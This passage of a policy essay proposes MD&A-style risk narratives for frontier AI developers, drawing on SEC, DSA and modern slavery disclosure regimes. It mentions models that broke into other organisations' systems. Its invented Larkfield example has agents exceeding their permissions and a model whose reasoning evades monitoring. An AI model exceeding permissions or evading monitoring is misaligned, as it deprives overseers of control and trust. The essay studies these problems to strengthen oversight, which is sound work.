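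Outside checks also depend largely on Anthropic's consent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an external review of the August edition but had not done so. METR reviewed it anyway, under varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it asked for no redactions.

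The brand argument is weaker. It explains grand warnings like those in the prospectus fairly well, but not why a company would reveal that it had left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months or miscalculated its own risk rating. Those admissions make Anthropic look careless, and outsiders would probably never have found out. The press coverage wasn't flattering either. Axios based the headline of its February article, *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), on an earlier report in the series.

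Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but now says he was wrong. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August edition, but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. He adds that this assumes the company is not silently leaving out the worst mistakes. Readers can't check that, but three ratings changed for the worse, which is hard to explain as marketing.

Still, the bad news has so far done Anthropic little harm. In August it again concluded that the benefits of its work outweighed the risks, and that its models did not meet the automated research threshold. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion from investors three months later. The newsletter's publisher had organised a statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking, which more than 1,000 people signed, but it did not stop the sale. A harder test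 would be a risk rating that obliged Anthropic to delay a profitable model, because its managers would then have a strong reason to choose a lower rating.

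## What happened when other laws required narratives about harm?

Anthropic writes its risk reports voluntarily, and a company required to write one may behave differently. Three existing laws give some idea of how. The SEC makes public companies describe how they manage cybersecurity, the European Union makes large online platforms assess the harm their services may cause, and the United Kingdom makes companies report on slavery in their supply chains.

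### The SEC's cybersecurity rule

In July 2023 the SEC adopted two cybersecurity disclosure requirements. Item 106 of Regulation S-K requires a company to describe in its annual report how it manages cybersecurity risks, how its board oversees them and which managers are responsible. The company must also disclose whether these risks have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to report a material incident within four business days. Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) explains that the four days start when the company decides the incident is material, and that it must decide "without unreasonable delay". The company can postpone the report only if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

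AT&T's filings show how differently companies respond to the two duties. Under Item 106, AT&T wrote in February 2024 that its audit committee oversaw cybersecurity and that its security chief led "a large team of highly trained security professionals". Almost any large company could have written that. In July it reported under Item 1.05 that hackers had copied records of customers' calls and texts from a cloud workspace between 14 and 25 April. This report was informative but delayed. AT&T had known about the theft since 19 April, and the Justice Department had approved the delay.

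*Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) studied 3,440 of the first sections that companies wrote under Item 106. Most of the content was new. In the companies' risk factors, about three-quarters of the cybersecurity sentences described possible harm. In the new sections, 43% of sentences described procedures for managing risk, and another third covered the roles of the board and management. The typical company kept its old warnings and added 29 sentences, more than doubling what it wrote on the subject.

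The new text contained only about five names or figures per hundred words, similar to ordinary risk factors. Companies that had suffered an attack did not write more, or more specifically, than other companies, after the researchers adjusted for size and other differences. A company's text tended to be about as long and as specific as that of its close competitors. Companies whose earlier annual reports contained more legal language wrote less and gave fewer details. The researchers attribute this to fear of lawsuits, although counting legal words is a crude way to measure that fear.

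Investors did not react noticeably more to longer or more specific sections. This is weak evidence that the sections were useless, because the test covered only 1,204 filings. Hope and colleagues needed about twelve times as many to detect a small effect in risk factors. Analysts did not discuss cybersecurity noticeably more on calls with managers either. Industry experts thought the rule was valuable mainly because it made companies document their procedures formally, which could improve security without giving investors any information.

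Haapamäki and Sihvonen also point out that vagueness may be sensible, since attackers can read the filings too. The SEC lets companies withhold technical details if disclosing them would interfere with their response to an attack. But concern about attackers doesn't explain why so many companies omitted details that wouldn't help one, such as how long they had taken to detect past attacks.

### Reports of cyberattacks

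The duty to report incidents produced more reports. The law firm Paul Hastings counted 75 disclosures from 48 companies between December 2023 and October 2024, and found that companies disclosed 60% more incidents after the SEC's cyber rule took effect (IT Brew, *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year*, 2025). But fewer than 10% of the incidents came with a description of their material impact. A lead author blamed the "squishiness" of materiality, which left companies worried that the SEC would punish them for failing to disclose.

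Many companies dealt with this worry by filing under the wrong item. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) describes a flurry of reports in early 2024 in which companies used Item 1.05, which is for material incidents, to say that an incident had not had a material impact. In May 2024, SEC staff told companies to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents. Companies then filed more of their voluntary reports under Item 8.01, which covers "other events". By February 2025, only 26 companies had used Item 1.05.

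The early reports also contained a lot of legal padding. When the National Law Review looked at the filings, every company that had used Item 1.05 had added a disclaimer about forward-looking statements, which an 8-K doesn't require. BreachRx, which sells software for handling incidents, reviewed 71 reports from 47 companies and found that 52% contained only the same vague language (Axios' *SEC disclosure rules baffle companies, one year later* (2024)). BreachRx has an interest in finding fault, but its result is consistent with the law firm's.

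Later reports seem to have been better. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* found that companies gave more detail about the affected systems and stolen data than they had just after the rule took effect, particularly under Item 1.05. This could be because SEC staff had explained what the item was for, or because companies with trivial incidents had stopped using it.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes copying the SEC's cybersecurity rule for AI and concludes that the rule, combined with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked". Strauss and colleagues are probably right that companies now report incidents faster and in a more comparable form. Their claim about enforcement is harder to assess. In October 2024 the SEC penalised Unisys and three other technology companies for misleading investors about break-ins. Unisys,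 which had described its cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had already got in, paid $4 million. But those filings came before the new rule, so the SEC was punishing half-truths of the kind Facebook had published, not thin descriptions under Item 106.

### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and children. They must also assess a new feature before launching it if it is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They choose and pay an outside auditor to check whether they have complied with the act, and then publish the risk assessment and the audit report.

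These assessments are closer to a safety narrative than anything the SEC requires, because they cover harm to the public whether or not it costs the company money. But the first ones, published in late 2024, disappointed most outside readers. DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024) questioned their timing, completeness and format. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found that the assessments and audits mostly neglected how platform design contributes to risk, and were vague about data, metrics and methods.

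*Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, compared three years of assessments from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It found that the documents, each more than 100 pages long, became better organised and easier to read, but that their content did not meaningfully improve. TikTok, for example, rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without explaining which rights were most affected or how it had reached the rating. X sorted its risks into three tiers but did not disclose the thresholds between them. Much as lawyers do when they write risk factors, Facebook listed ways its moderation "can manifest" as harm, such as removing posts that broke no rules, but did not report how often this had happened.

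ECNL judged the documents against its own recommendations, and a campaign group will nearly always want more detail. Its best evidence, though, comes from the moderation statistics that the DSA requires platforms to publish in separate, regular transparency reports. In the first half of 2025, YouTube users complained about 483,750 moderation decisions, and YouTube reversed 247,357 of them, or 51%. TikTok restored about 43% of the items that users complained about, while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate.

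These figures are compatible, because users mostly complain about decisions that look wrong. Managers should still be able to explain such a large gap, but neither company did so in its risk assessment. The separate statistics were useful because they showed readers what the narrative had left out.

Some metrics in the assessments were of little use. X reported that users appealed about 2% of the posts it had given a "restricted reach" label, and that it reversed its decision in 1% of those appeals. X concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate. That calculation does not account for the roughly 98% of labelled posts that nobody appealed, or for harmful posts that X failed to label.

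The Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) found a similar lack of progress when they compared the assessments published in late 2025 with the earlier set. Their joint review covered the same five platforms plus Google Search and LinkedIn. EPD's summary reports no meaningful change in how the companies described threats to elections and public debate. The companies still blamed these threats mostly on outsiders rather than on the design of their own services.

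The wording did change in places, and as in *Lazy Prices*, the useful information was in some of those changes from the previous reports. Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports* reported that LinkedIn had removed references to earlier commitments on health misinformation and civic integrity, while TikTok had expanded its disclosures on hate speech, elections and fact-checking.

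The 2026 assessments contain more new material, though not all of them have appeared yet. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, published detailed guidelines on protecting children. Most companies now compare their own practices with those guidelines, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Snapchat added the risks of children under 13 getting access and of criminals recruiting minors. Google added the risks of unhealthy relationships with chatbots and of people turning to AI when thinking about suicide.

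X was less forthcoming. The Commission was investigating whether X's Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of people without their consent. X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly treated the problem as one of images made elsewhere.

The audits can reveal a disagreement that the company would prefer to play down. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The audit gave readers a clear second opinion but did not change Pornhub's practice.

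### The Commission starts to fine

The DSA lets the Commission fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. It first fined a company for a poor risk assessment in May 2026, when it ordered the online marketplace Temu to pay €200 million. The fine was partly for boilerplate, because Temu had based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

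The Commission could show that this mattered because it had commissioned an independent organisation to buy products on Temu and test them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. Temu had seriously underestimated how often its customers would come across illegal products.

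In July the Commission imposed a larger fine on AliExpress, another marketplace (European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026)). It covered both the company's assessment and its failure to reduce the risk. According to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026), AliExpress had, among other faults, overestimated how well its system detected illegal products and underestimated its moderators' workload. AliExpress called the decision disproportionate (Jahangir's *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (2026)).

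It is too early to know whether the fines will improve the assessments. Temu has promised an analysis tailored to its own platform, with "reliable metrics" for whether its safeguards work (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026)). The Commission accepted the plan in late October and gave Temu four months to produce an interim assessment, so outsiders cannot judge the result before 2027, more than two years after the Commission opened its investigation.

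On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), Meta had identified this risk, which remained largely unchanged over its first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, Meta's own reports will have helped to show that it knew about a problem and did too little. That is good for accountability, but companies that share Anthropic's worry about having their warnings used against them may respond by describing persistent problems more vaguely.

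### Statements under the UK Modern Slavery Act

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 covers companies that do business in the country and have a worldwide turnover of at least £36 million. Each must publish a yearly statement of the steps it has taken to keep slavery and human trafficking out of its business and supply chains. A company can also comply by stating that it has taken no steps. The act suggests six subjects for the statement, such as where the risk of slavery is greatest and how well the company's measures work, but requires none of them. The board must approve the statement, and a director must sign it.

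The act sets no fine. The government can seek an injunction ordering a company to publish a statement, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group, reported in 2021 that the government had not obtained one in five years.

In 2019 Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, who reviewed the act for the government, reported an estimate that around 40% of the companies it covered were not complying with the duty at all. The figure is rough because the government had no list of those companies. The reviewers thought the act had raised awareness of slavery in supply chains, but that a number of companies were treating it as a box-ticking exercise.

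Well-known companies complied more often, though many of their statements were badly written. The Financial Reporting Council, which oversees UK company reporting, worked with Lancaster University and the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner on a review of 100 listed companies, published in 2022. About one in ten companies had no modern slavery statement, and only about a third of the statements were clear and easy to read. Board approval and a director's signature evidently do not guarantee a useful document.

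Australia's Modern Slavery Act of 2018 made a similar list of subjects compulsory but also set no fines. In *Paper Promises?* (2022), the Human Rights Law Centre and other groups examined early statements from 102 companies in sectors with known risks. About three-quarters did not cover everything the law required, and about half missed obvious risks in their supply chains. The compulsory list therefore did not achieve much without enforcement.

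### Comparing the duties

The table treats the SEC's two cybersecurity duties separately, because companies responded to them so differently.

| Feature | Annual cybersecurity section | Cyber incident report | DSA assessment | UK slavery statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed topics | Yes | Yes | Yes, but broad | Suggested only |
| Event trigger | No | Material incident | Launch of a risky feature | No |
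| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly | No |
| Regulator who replies | Some comment letters | Comment letters and staff guidance | Investigations and orders | Rarely |
| Penalties | SEC can sue | SEC can sue | Up to 6% of revenue | No fine |
| Result | New content, few specifics | Many vague reports at first, more detail later | Little improvement for three years, some new risks in 2026 | Many missing or unclear |

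The topics a regulator lists seem to strongly affect what companies write about. Under Item 106, companies wrote mainly about procedures and oversight because the SEC asked for those. Similarly, the platforms began comparing themselves with the Commission's guidelines on children once the guidelines existed. But a company can cover a topic without disclosing how large the risk is or whether its safeguards work.

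Event triggers produced more facts, since a company that reports a break-in has to mention at least some of what happened. The DSA's trigger also gave the Commission a reason to act quickly. In April 2024 it opened a case against TikTok for launching an app that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risk that the app could be addictive. TikTok suspended the rewards in the EU within days and agreed that August to withdraw them permanently. But someone has to decide when an event qualifies, and some companies got this wrong at first by reporting immaterial cyberattacks as material.

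The evidence on audits and penalties is less encouraging. The platforms faced yearly audits and the threat of very large fines from the start, yet ECNL saw no real improvement in content over three rounds. A high maximum fine may have little effect until the regulator has fined a company for a bad report and explained what was wrong with it. Temu's case is the first real test of this. The new material in the 2026 assessments can't show whether the fine led to better reports, because much of it follows guidelines that the Commission published before it fined Temu.

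We can't tell from three laws which features a good law needs, although one counterexample is enough to show that a feature isn't sufficient by itself. The DSA has all five features and the UK act has almost none, so even if the DSA assessments become much better, we won't know whether the audits, the fines or the Commission's replies were responsible. The laws also cover different kinds of harm, and the people judging the results used different methods. Haapamäki and Sihvonen relied mostly on software, law firms read incident reports, and campaign groups did much of the work on platforms and slavery. Hardly anyone has tested whether people who read these documents predict later harm better than people who haven't.

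The DSA is probably the closest guide to what would happen with frontier developers. It requires risk assessments from only about two dozen services, so a regulator can read each one closely, whereas the SEC receives thousands of reports. The assessments also address harm to the public. But the Commission could check Temu's assessment by buying chargers and baby toys. Regulators would find it much harder to prove that a safety narrative had understated the danger from a model that a developer uses only internally, because they can't buy access to it.

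## What would a management risk narrative for a frontier developer contain?

Nobody appears to have drafted an AI safety version of Item 303, but several people have proposed parts of one. They disagree mostly about whom the narrative should be written for, and much of its content depends on that choice.

### Proposals written for investors

Strauss and colleagues propose that the SEC add a section to the 10-K in which each company explains how it uses AI, who oversees it, how it tests its systems and which outside suppliers it depends on. They would also add an item to the 8-K for AI incidents, such as a model mispricing loans or an outage interrupting a service. Companies would have to report only incidents that had a meaningful effect on operations, customers, legal compliance or results.

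Companies rarely volunteer this kind of news. Strauss and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of AI-related 8-Ks filed between November 2022 and September 2025. About two-thirds were positive, and safety rarely came up.

An earlier version of the proposal, the Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), lists signs that should make a company consider filing an 8-K, such as a jump in harmful outputs or in the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). These figures would interest anyone worried about safety, but companies would use them only to decide whether to file and would not have to publish them.

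Anthropic and OpenAI were private when these proposals came out in 2025. Strauss and colleagues therefore also want to reverse parts of a 2012 law, the JOBS Act, which raised from 500 to 2,000 the number of shareholders at which most private companies must start reporting. A fund that pools money from many investors counts as one shareholder, and employees who received shares as pay don't count. Anthropic's listing has since brought it under the SEC's rules, but OpenAI is still outside them.

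A separate article by Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, describes two competing stories about AI risk, one about a superintelligence that escapes human control and the other about companies chasing profit and market share. It argues that only the second "belongs in corporate filings". That position was easier to defend in October 2025 than it is now. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI have since broken into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic has described its own cases in a prospectus. Competition may well be the reason developers take such risks, but readers of filings also need to know what the models did.

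A simpler view is that the SEC needs no new rule, because the general duty to discuss known trends already covers AI wherever it matters to investors. The SEC used this reasoning when it abolished the separate requirement to discuss inflation. The SEC's *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021) gives another supporting example, the payments that drug companies often owe a partner if a drug reaches a certain milestone. An old rule on off-balance-sheet arrangements did not cover these payments, but SEC staff saw that companies typically discussed them in the MD&A. Strauss and colleagues partly agree, since their first step is an SEC guidance note on how the existing rules apply to AI.

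For investors in a company like Anthropic, existing rules may be nearly enough. But they do much less for anyone who doesn't own shares.

### Proposals written for other readers

Chakravorti wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about how its products could harm everyone else. It would explain who checks the AI's work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. This is a good question because a general answer would be obviously evasive. Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's existing disclosures about its public benefit describe effort rather than results.

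But some of the harms he has in mind are hard for a developer to report. One of his examples is a Polish doctor who relied too much on an algorithm and became less skilled. Anthropic's managers usually wouldn't know about a case like this unless a hospital told them.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different information to different readers. Governments would receive everything, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards, and a developer would have to contribute reports to see anyone else's. The reports would cover "near misses" as well as actual harm. They could be much franker than a public document, but the public would not see them and would have to trust that someone who did would act on them.

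The most recent proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out five principles for legislation. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the first would require a risk assessment every time a company starts training a new frontier model or starts using one internally. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents and share the most sensitive information with regulators or independent evaluators. An assessment at the start of training would come much earlier than the transparency reports California requires at release, but like those reports, it would cover only one model.

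Amodei's essay also includes a small piece of management narrative. Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January to give staff time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei adds that no incident prompted the delay. A required narrative should also explain what fell short and how managers will decide that the work is finished.

Anthropic (2026) had already published a more detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, in June. It would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Each report would describe material changes in the models' capabilities since the last one and assess the risk that remains after safeguards. Developers could redact some material, but readers of the public version should still be able to reach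 a conclusion about the risk similar to the one they would reach from the full report. An independent evaluator would publish a review.

This proposal is the closest to a management risk narrative. It is similar to what Anthropic already does voluntarily, so Anthropic would bear less of the cost than its competitors. It covers what has changed in the models, but not how managers expect the risk to change next.

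| Proposal | Main readers | When | Does harm to the public count by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing SEC rules | Investors | Quarterly | No |
| Strauss and colleagues | Investors | Yearly and after incidents | No |
| Chakravorti | The public and investors | Alongside the prospectus | Yes |
| Kolt and colleagues | Governments, developers, experts | Left open | Yes |
| Amodei | Regulators, evaluators and partly the public | Each new training run or internal deployment | Yes |
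| Anthropic framework | The public | Every six months | Yes |

Congress is unlikely to adopt any of these soon. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised AI legislation, but one professor of public affairs told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto it.

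### Translating Item 303

Which risks count as material depends on the reader. In its prospectus for investors, which Ortutay quotes, Anthropic warns that models developing too fast for adequate safety measures "could increase the likelihood of safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Investors might reasonably care about all three in the same way, as costs to the company.

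It would be better to replace "investor" with someone responsible for protecting others, such as a regulator, an insurer or the head of security at a hospital, than with "member of the public." An investor has a definite decision to make, but most people have no comparable decision about a frontier model. A fact would then be material if someone with that responsibility would probably consider it important in deciding what precautions to take. For example, a developer would have to disclose that its models had become harder to monitor, even if no customer minded.

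Item 303 covers what management knows. At an AI developer, the relevant information may be known only to a few safety researchers, or be in transcripts that nobody has read. Anthropic took about seven months to discover a break-in by one of its models. A safety duty could therefore treat managers as knowing whatever the heads of safety and security knew, along with anything they learned from outside evaluators working inside the company. Amodei's third principle would require every frontier developer to accept such evaluators.

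A developer could still avoid disclosing a risk by not looking for it. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously. One remedy is to require developers to list what they have not checked. A disclosure such as "We did not test whether the model can disable its own monitoring" would be embarrassing to publish but informative to readers.

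Six months seems a reasonable starting point for the reporting period. Financial reports compare one fiscal year or quarter with another, but a frontier developer's yearly safety report would often describe models that the company no longer uses. Anthropic's framework notes that reports may need to be more frequent if progress accelerates. The narrative could also look 12 months ahead, which would usually cover at least the next model; beyond that, managers would mostly be guessing. SEC staff guidance reproduced in Deloitte's *Topic 9* uses the same 12-month division for a company's cash needs.

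Managers writing an MD&A start from accounts that follow common rules. If revenue falls, the accounts show it and the managers have to explain it. Safety has no equivalent accounts, so a developer can report fewer incidents just by changing its definition of an "incident".

A management risk narrative needs a short table of figures that the company reports the same way each time. If the company changes a definition, it should recalculate the old figures, as companies do when they restate their accounts. If it replaces a test because models already score near the maximum, it should run the new test on the previous model too. Otherwise readers who see that the previous model scored 97% on the old test and the new model scored 40% on the new one can't tell whether the new model is more capable.

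*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators of frontier AI start mostly with broad principles, supervise developers closely, and add specific rules as they learn more. Specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking, while principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. The paper also allows for some requirements to be more specific than others. For a risk narrative, the regulator could prescribe a few figures and leave managers to explain them in their own words.

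The narrative should also cover models that a company uses only internally. Developers could use an existing format for this part. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, proposes that developers describe their safeguards and remaining risks using a common standard that would satisfy three sets of regulations.

### A 1% chance of disaster

The "reasonably likely" threshold is the hardest part of Item 303 to adapt to frontier AI, because it excludes remote events no matter how bad they would be. The table shows three invented risks at one developer. In this example, even a few deaths would be material, and a probability-times-magnitude rule would require disclosure above ten expected deaths a year.

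| Event | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | "Reasonably likely" | Probability times magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent disrupts a hospital's systems | 50% | 4 | 2 | Disclose | Leave out |
| A model helps terrorists carry out a major attack | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | Leave out | Disclose |
| A model causes human extinction | 1 in a million | 8 billion | 8,000 | Leave out | Disclose |

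Few lawyers would advise a company that a 1% chance is "reasonably likely," so the developer reports the hospital risk and omits the attack risk, even though the attack has 500 times as many expected deaths.

The threshold also looks at one company and a short period at a time. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance per year of contributing to such an attack, and that these chances are independent and stay the same. The chance of at least one attack in ten years is then:

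1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 39.5%

That is close to the 40% that one former SEC commissioner thought "reasonably likely" might mean. All five developers could correctly leave the risk out of every report for a decade, even if the public faced roughly a 40% chance of an attack over that decade.

Multiplying probability by magnitude solves this problem but sets the bar for disclosure too low when the possible harm is extreme. If the threshold is ten expected deaths, a developer has to disclose any risk of *H* deaths with a probability above 10 ÷ *H*. That cutoff is one in 10,000 for the attack and one in 800 million for extinction, and no manager could show that the chance of extinction is below that. Almost any change to a powerful model or its security might then qualify, including a slightly longer memory or a new office with weaker locks, so lawyers would list everything, as they do with risk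 factors.

Securities lawyers have worried about this sort of expansion even under the existing threshold. A 1991 SEC speech quotes a complaint that the agency was interpreting the MD&A rule as if it read "Disclose on a quarterly basis all material information, historical or prospective".

The probabilities are also very uncertain. If experts' estimates of the attack's probability range from 0.001% to 1%, the expected deaths range from one to 1,000, so the developer can choose an estimate on either side of the threshold.

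A more workable rule might add a second condition. After a first report covering every severe risk, a developer would discuss a risk again only if its expected harm was above the threshold and new evidence would change a knowledgeable reader's estimate by, say, at least half. An increase from 1% to 1.5%, which adds 500 expected deaths, would qualify. The developer would not have to discuss extinction risk in every report just because it is so large. The developer should measure the change from the last time it discussed the risk, because otherwise a risk could grow by 10% in every report and never qualify. With this baseline, that risk would qualify at the fifth increase (1.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 1.61).

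Nobody can reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 1.5% risk, so managers could use these numbers only as a guide to judgement. They would look for facts such as a failed safeguard or an unexpected ability. It is easier to tell whether the evidence has changed than to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and the answer is more useful to someone who already knows that AI could be dangerous.

Put together, the duty might read:

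> At least every six months, a frontier developer's managers must describe any trend, event or gap in their knowledge that has materially changed the risk of serious harm to the public from the company's models, or that may do so in the next 12 months. They must cover models used only inside the company, give the same measures as in earlier reports, explain the main changes, and say what they expect to happen next. They need not repeat a risk if there is no significant new evidence about it.

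### Two years at a fictional developer

Larkfield is an invented company that trains frontier models and lets AI agents do much of its research. The figures below cover two full years, to keep the example short. An "incident" is any case in which an agent exceeded its permissions.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions inside the company | 20 million | 120 million |
| Known safety incidents | 40 | 96 |
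| Caught by automatic monitoring | 36 | 60 |
| Found independently by people | 16 | 60 |
| Found by both | 12 | 24 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 20 | 24 |
| Saturated tests | 5 | 15 |
| Code changes | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Code changes reviewed by people | 160,000 (80%) | 300,000 (30%) |

Larkfield's lawyers could deal with all of this in a paragraph of boilerplate:

> Our models may behave unexpectedly, and our safeguards may not always be effective. As our models become more capable and autonomous, we may be unable to detect or prevent harmful actions in time. We increasingly rely on AI to write and review software, which may introduce errors or vulnerabilities. Our tests may not identify every risk. We have had safety incidents and may have more. Any of these events could harm others, damage our reputation, lead to litigation or regulation, and adversely affect our business.

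Its managers could instead write something like an MD&A:

> Our agents exceeded their permissions at least 96 times in Year 2, compared with 40 in Year 1. We ran six times as many sessions, so the known rate fell from 2.0 to 0.8 per million. But our monitoring got worse. Of the 60 incidents people found independently, the monitoring system had caught only 24 (40%), compared with 12 of 16 (75%) the year before. We estimate that about 54 incidents remain undiscovered, up from 8. The main cause is a model we introduced in March, whose written reasoning is harder for the monitoring system to interpret. People reviewed 30% of code changes, down from 80%. They reviewed almost twice as many changes as in Year 1, but our agents produced five times as many. At least seven incidents began with a change to access controls that nobody had reviewed. Our newest model scores close to the maximum on 15 of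 our 24 tests for dangerous capabilities, so we will not be able to use those tests to determine whether the next model is more dangerous. We expect people to review only 10% to 15% of changes next year. From June, we will require human review of every change to monitoring or access controls. Until then, we expect the number of undiscovered incidents to keep rising. We will replace the monitoring system if it catches fewer than 60% of simulated incidents in April.

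The estimate of undiscovered incidents relies on a method biologists use to count animals. If the monitoring system caught 40% of the incidents that people found independently, it probably caught about 40% of all incidents. Since it caught 60, the total would be about 150, of which 96 are known. This assumes that people and the monitoring system don't tend to notice the same incidents. If both mostly catch the obvious ones, the true total is higher.

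| Test | Boilerplate | MD&A-style text |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the company | Fails. A competitor could publish every sentence | Passes. The figures, causes and dates belong to Larkfield |
| Changes with the facts | Fails. Every sentence was equally true in Year 1 | Passes. Almost every sentence would have to change |
| Differs between companies | Fails, if competitors use the same wording | Probably passes, but readers need competitors' figures to compare |
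| Predicts something | Fails. It rules almost nothing out | Unproven, but readers can check several forecasts within a year |

Both texts cover the same subjects, and nothing in the boilerplate is false. But a security expert would learn from it only that there had been incidents at Larkfield, which she would already have assumed. From the longer text, she would learn that Larkfield's monitoring now misses more than half of incidents and that this will probably get worse before June. If her hospital used Larkfield's agents, she might restrict their access until then.

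Existing SEC rules might not require the longer text even if Larkfield were a listed company, because managers could omit the subject from the MD&A if the incidents cost little to fix and no customers seemed likely to leave.

Managers could also write a specific paragraph that misleads:

> Our agents became much safer in Year 2. Known incidents per million sessions fell by 60%, and people reviewed 140,000 more code changes than in Year 1.

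Both figures are correct, and the paragraph passes the tests for specificity and change. It would still mislead readers about Larkfield's risk, because the known rate fell partly due to worse monitoring and the extra reviews covered only a small part of the extra code. Requiring the same table in every report would make this harder to hide, since readers could see that unreviewed changes had risen from 40,000 to 700,000. But they would still depend on what managers chose to explain about why the monitoring had failed.

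## Could such a duty be enforced without producing boilerplate?

Larkfield's lawyers would probably cut most of the longer text. They would argue that it helps anyone who wants to sue the company, reveals too much to competitors and attackers, and may go beyond what the government can constitutionally make a company say. Legislators can reduce each of these problems, though some of the fixes would leave the public with less information.

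### Who should punish a bad report?

Private plaintiffs have a strong motive to find errors, and they don't depend on an agency's budget or politics. But judges in securities cases have tended to accept long, vague warnings and to object when a company leaves a risk out. If people could also sue over omissions, as they can under Section 11 of the Securities Act, developers could no longer safely stay silent about a risk, but their lawyers would have another reason to list every possible one.

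California let only its attorney general enforce SB 53's penalties. A regulator can ask for a better report before punishing anyone, which a plaintiff's lawyer has little reason to do. Still, removing private suits would not make text specific by itself. In the earlier model of the drafter's choice, a specific warning costs $1.69 million more to publish than a generic one even if nobody can sue. To change the company's choice, a regulator would need:

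chance of a fine × size of the fine > $1.69 million

If the regulator fined one vague report in ten, each fine would have to exceed $16.9 million to deter vagueness. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too low even if the regulator caught every vague report, unless each report counted as several violations. An order to rewrite the report might work better, because a company gains little by filing a generic report if it expects to have to publish a specific one later.

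Regulators can also have political motives. Anthropic, which is fighting the Department of War in court, warned in its prospectus that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A developer that expects a hostile official to read its report will write cautiously. One partial remedy is to let the agency demand information and corrections but require it to seek any fine in court.

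A third design adds a narrow safe harbor to enforcement by a regulator. The 1995 safe harbor encourages companies to add more and more warnings. A safety law could instead protect only statements that give the relevant figures, explain the cause and have a reasonable basis at the time. Larkfield would not be liable for predicting that people would review 10% to 15% of code changes if the figure turned out to be 6%. But it would be liable for reporting that its monitoring had caught 24 of 60 incidents when its own records showed 14.

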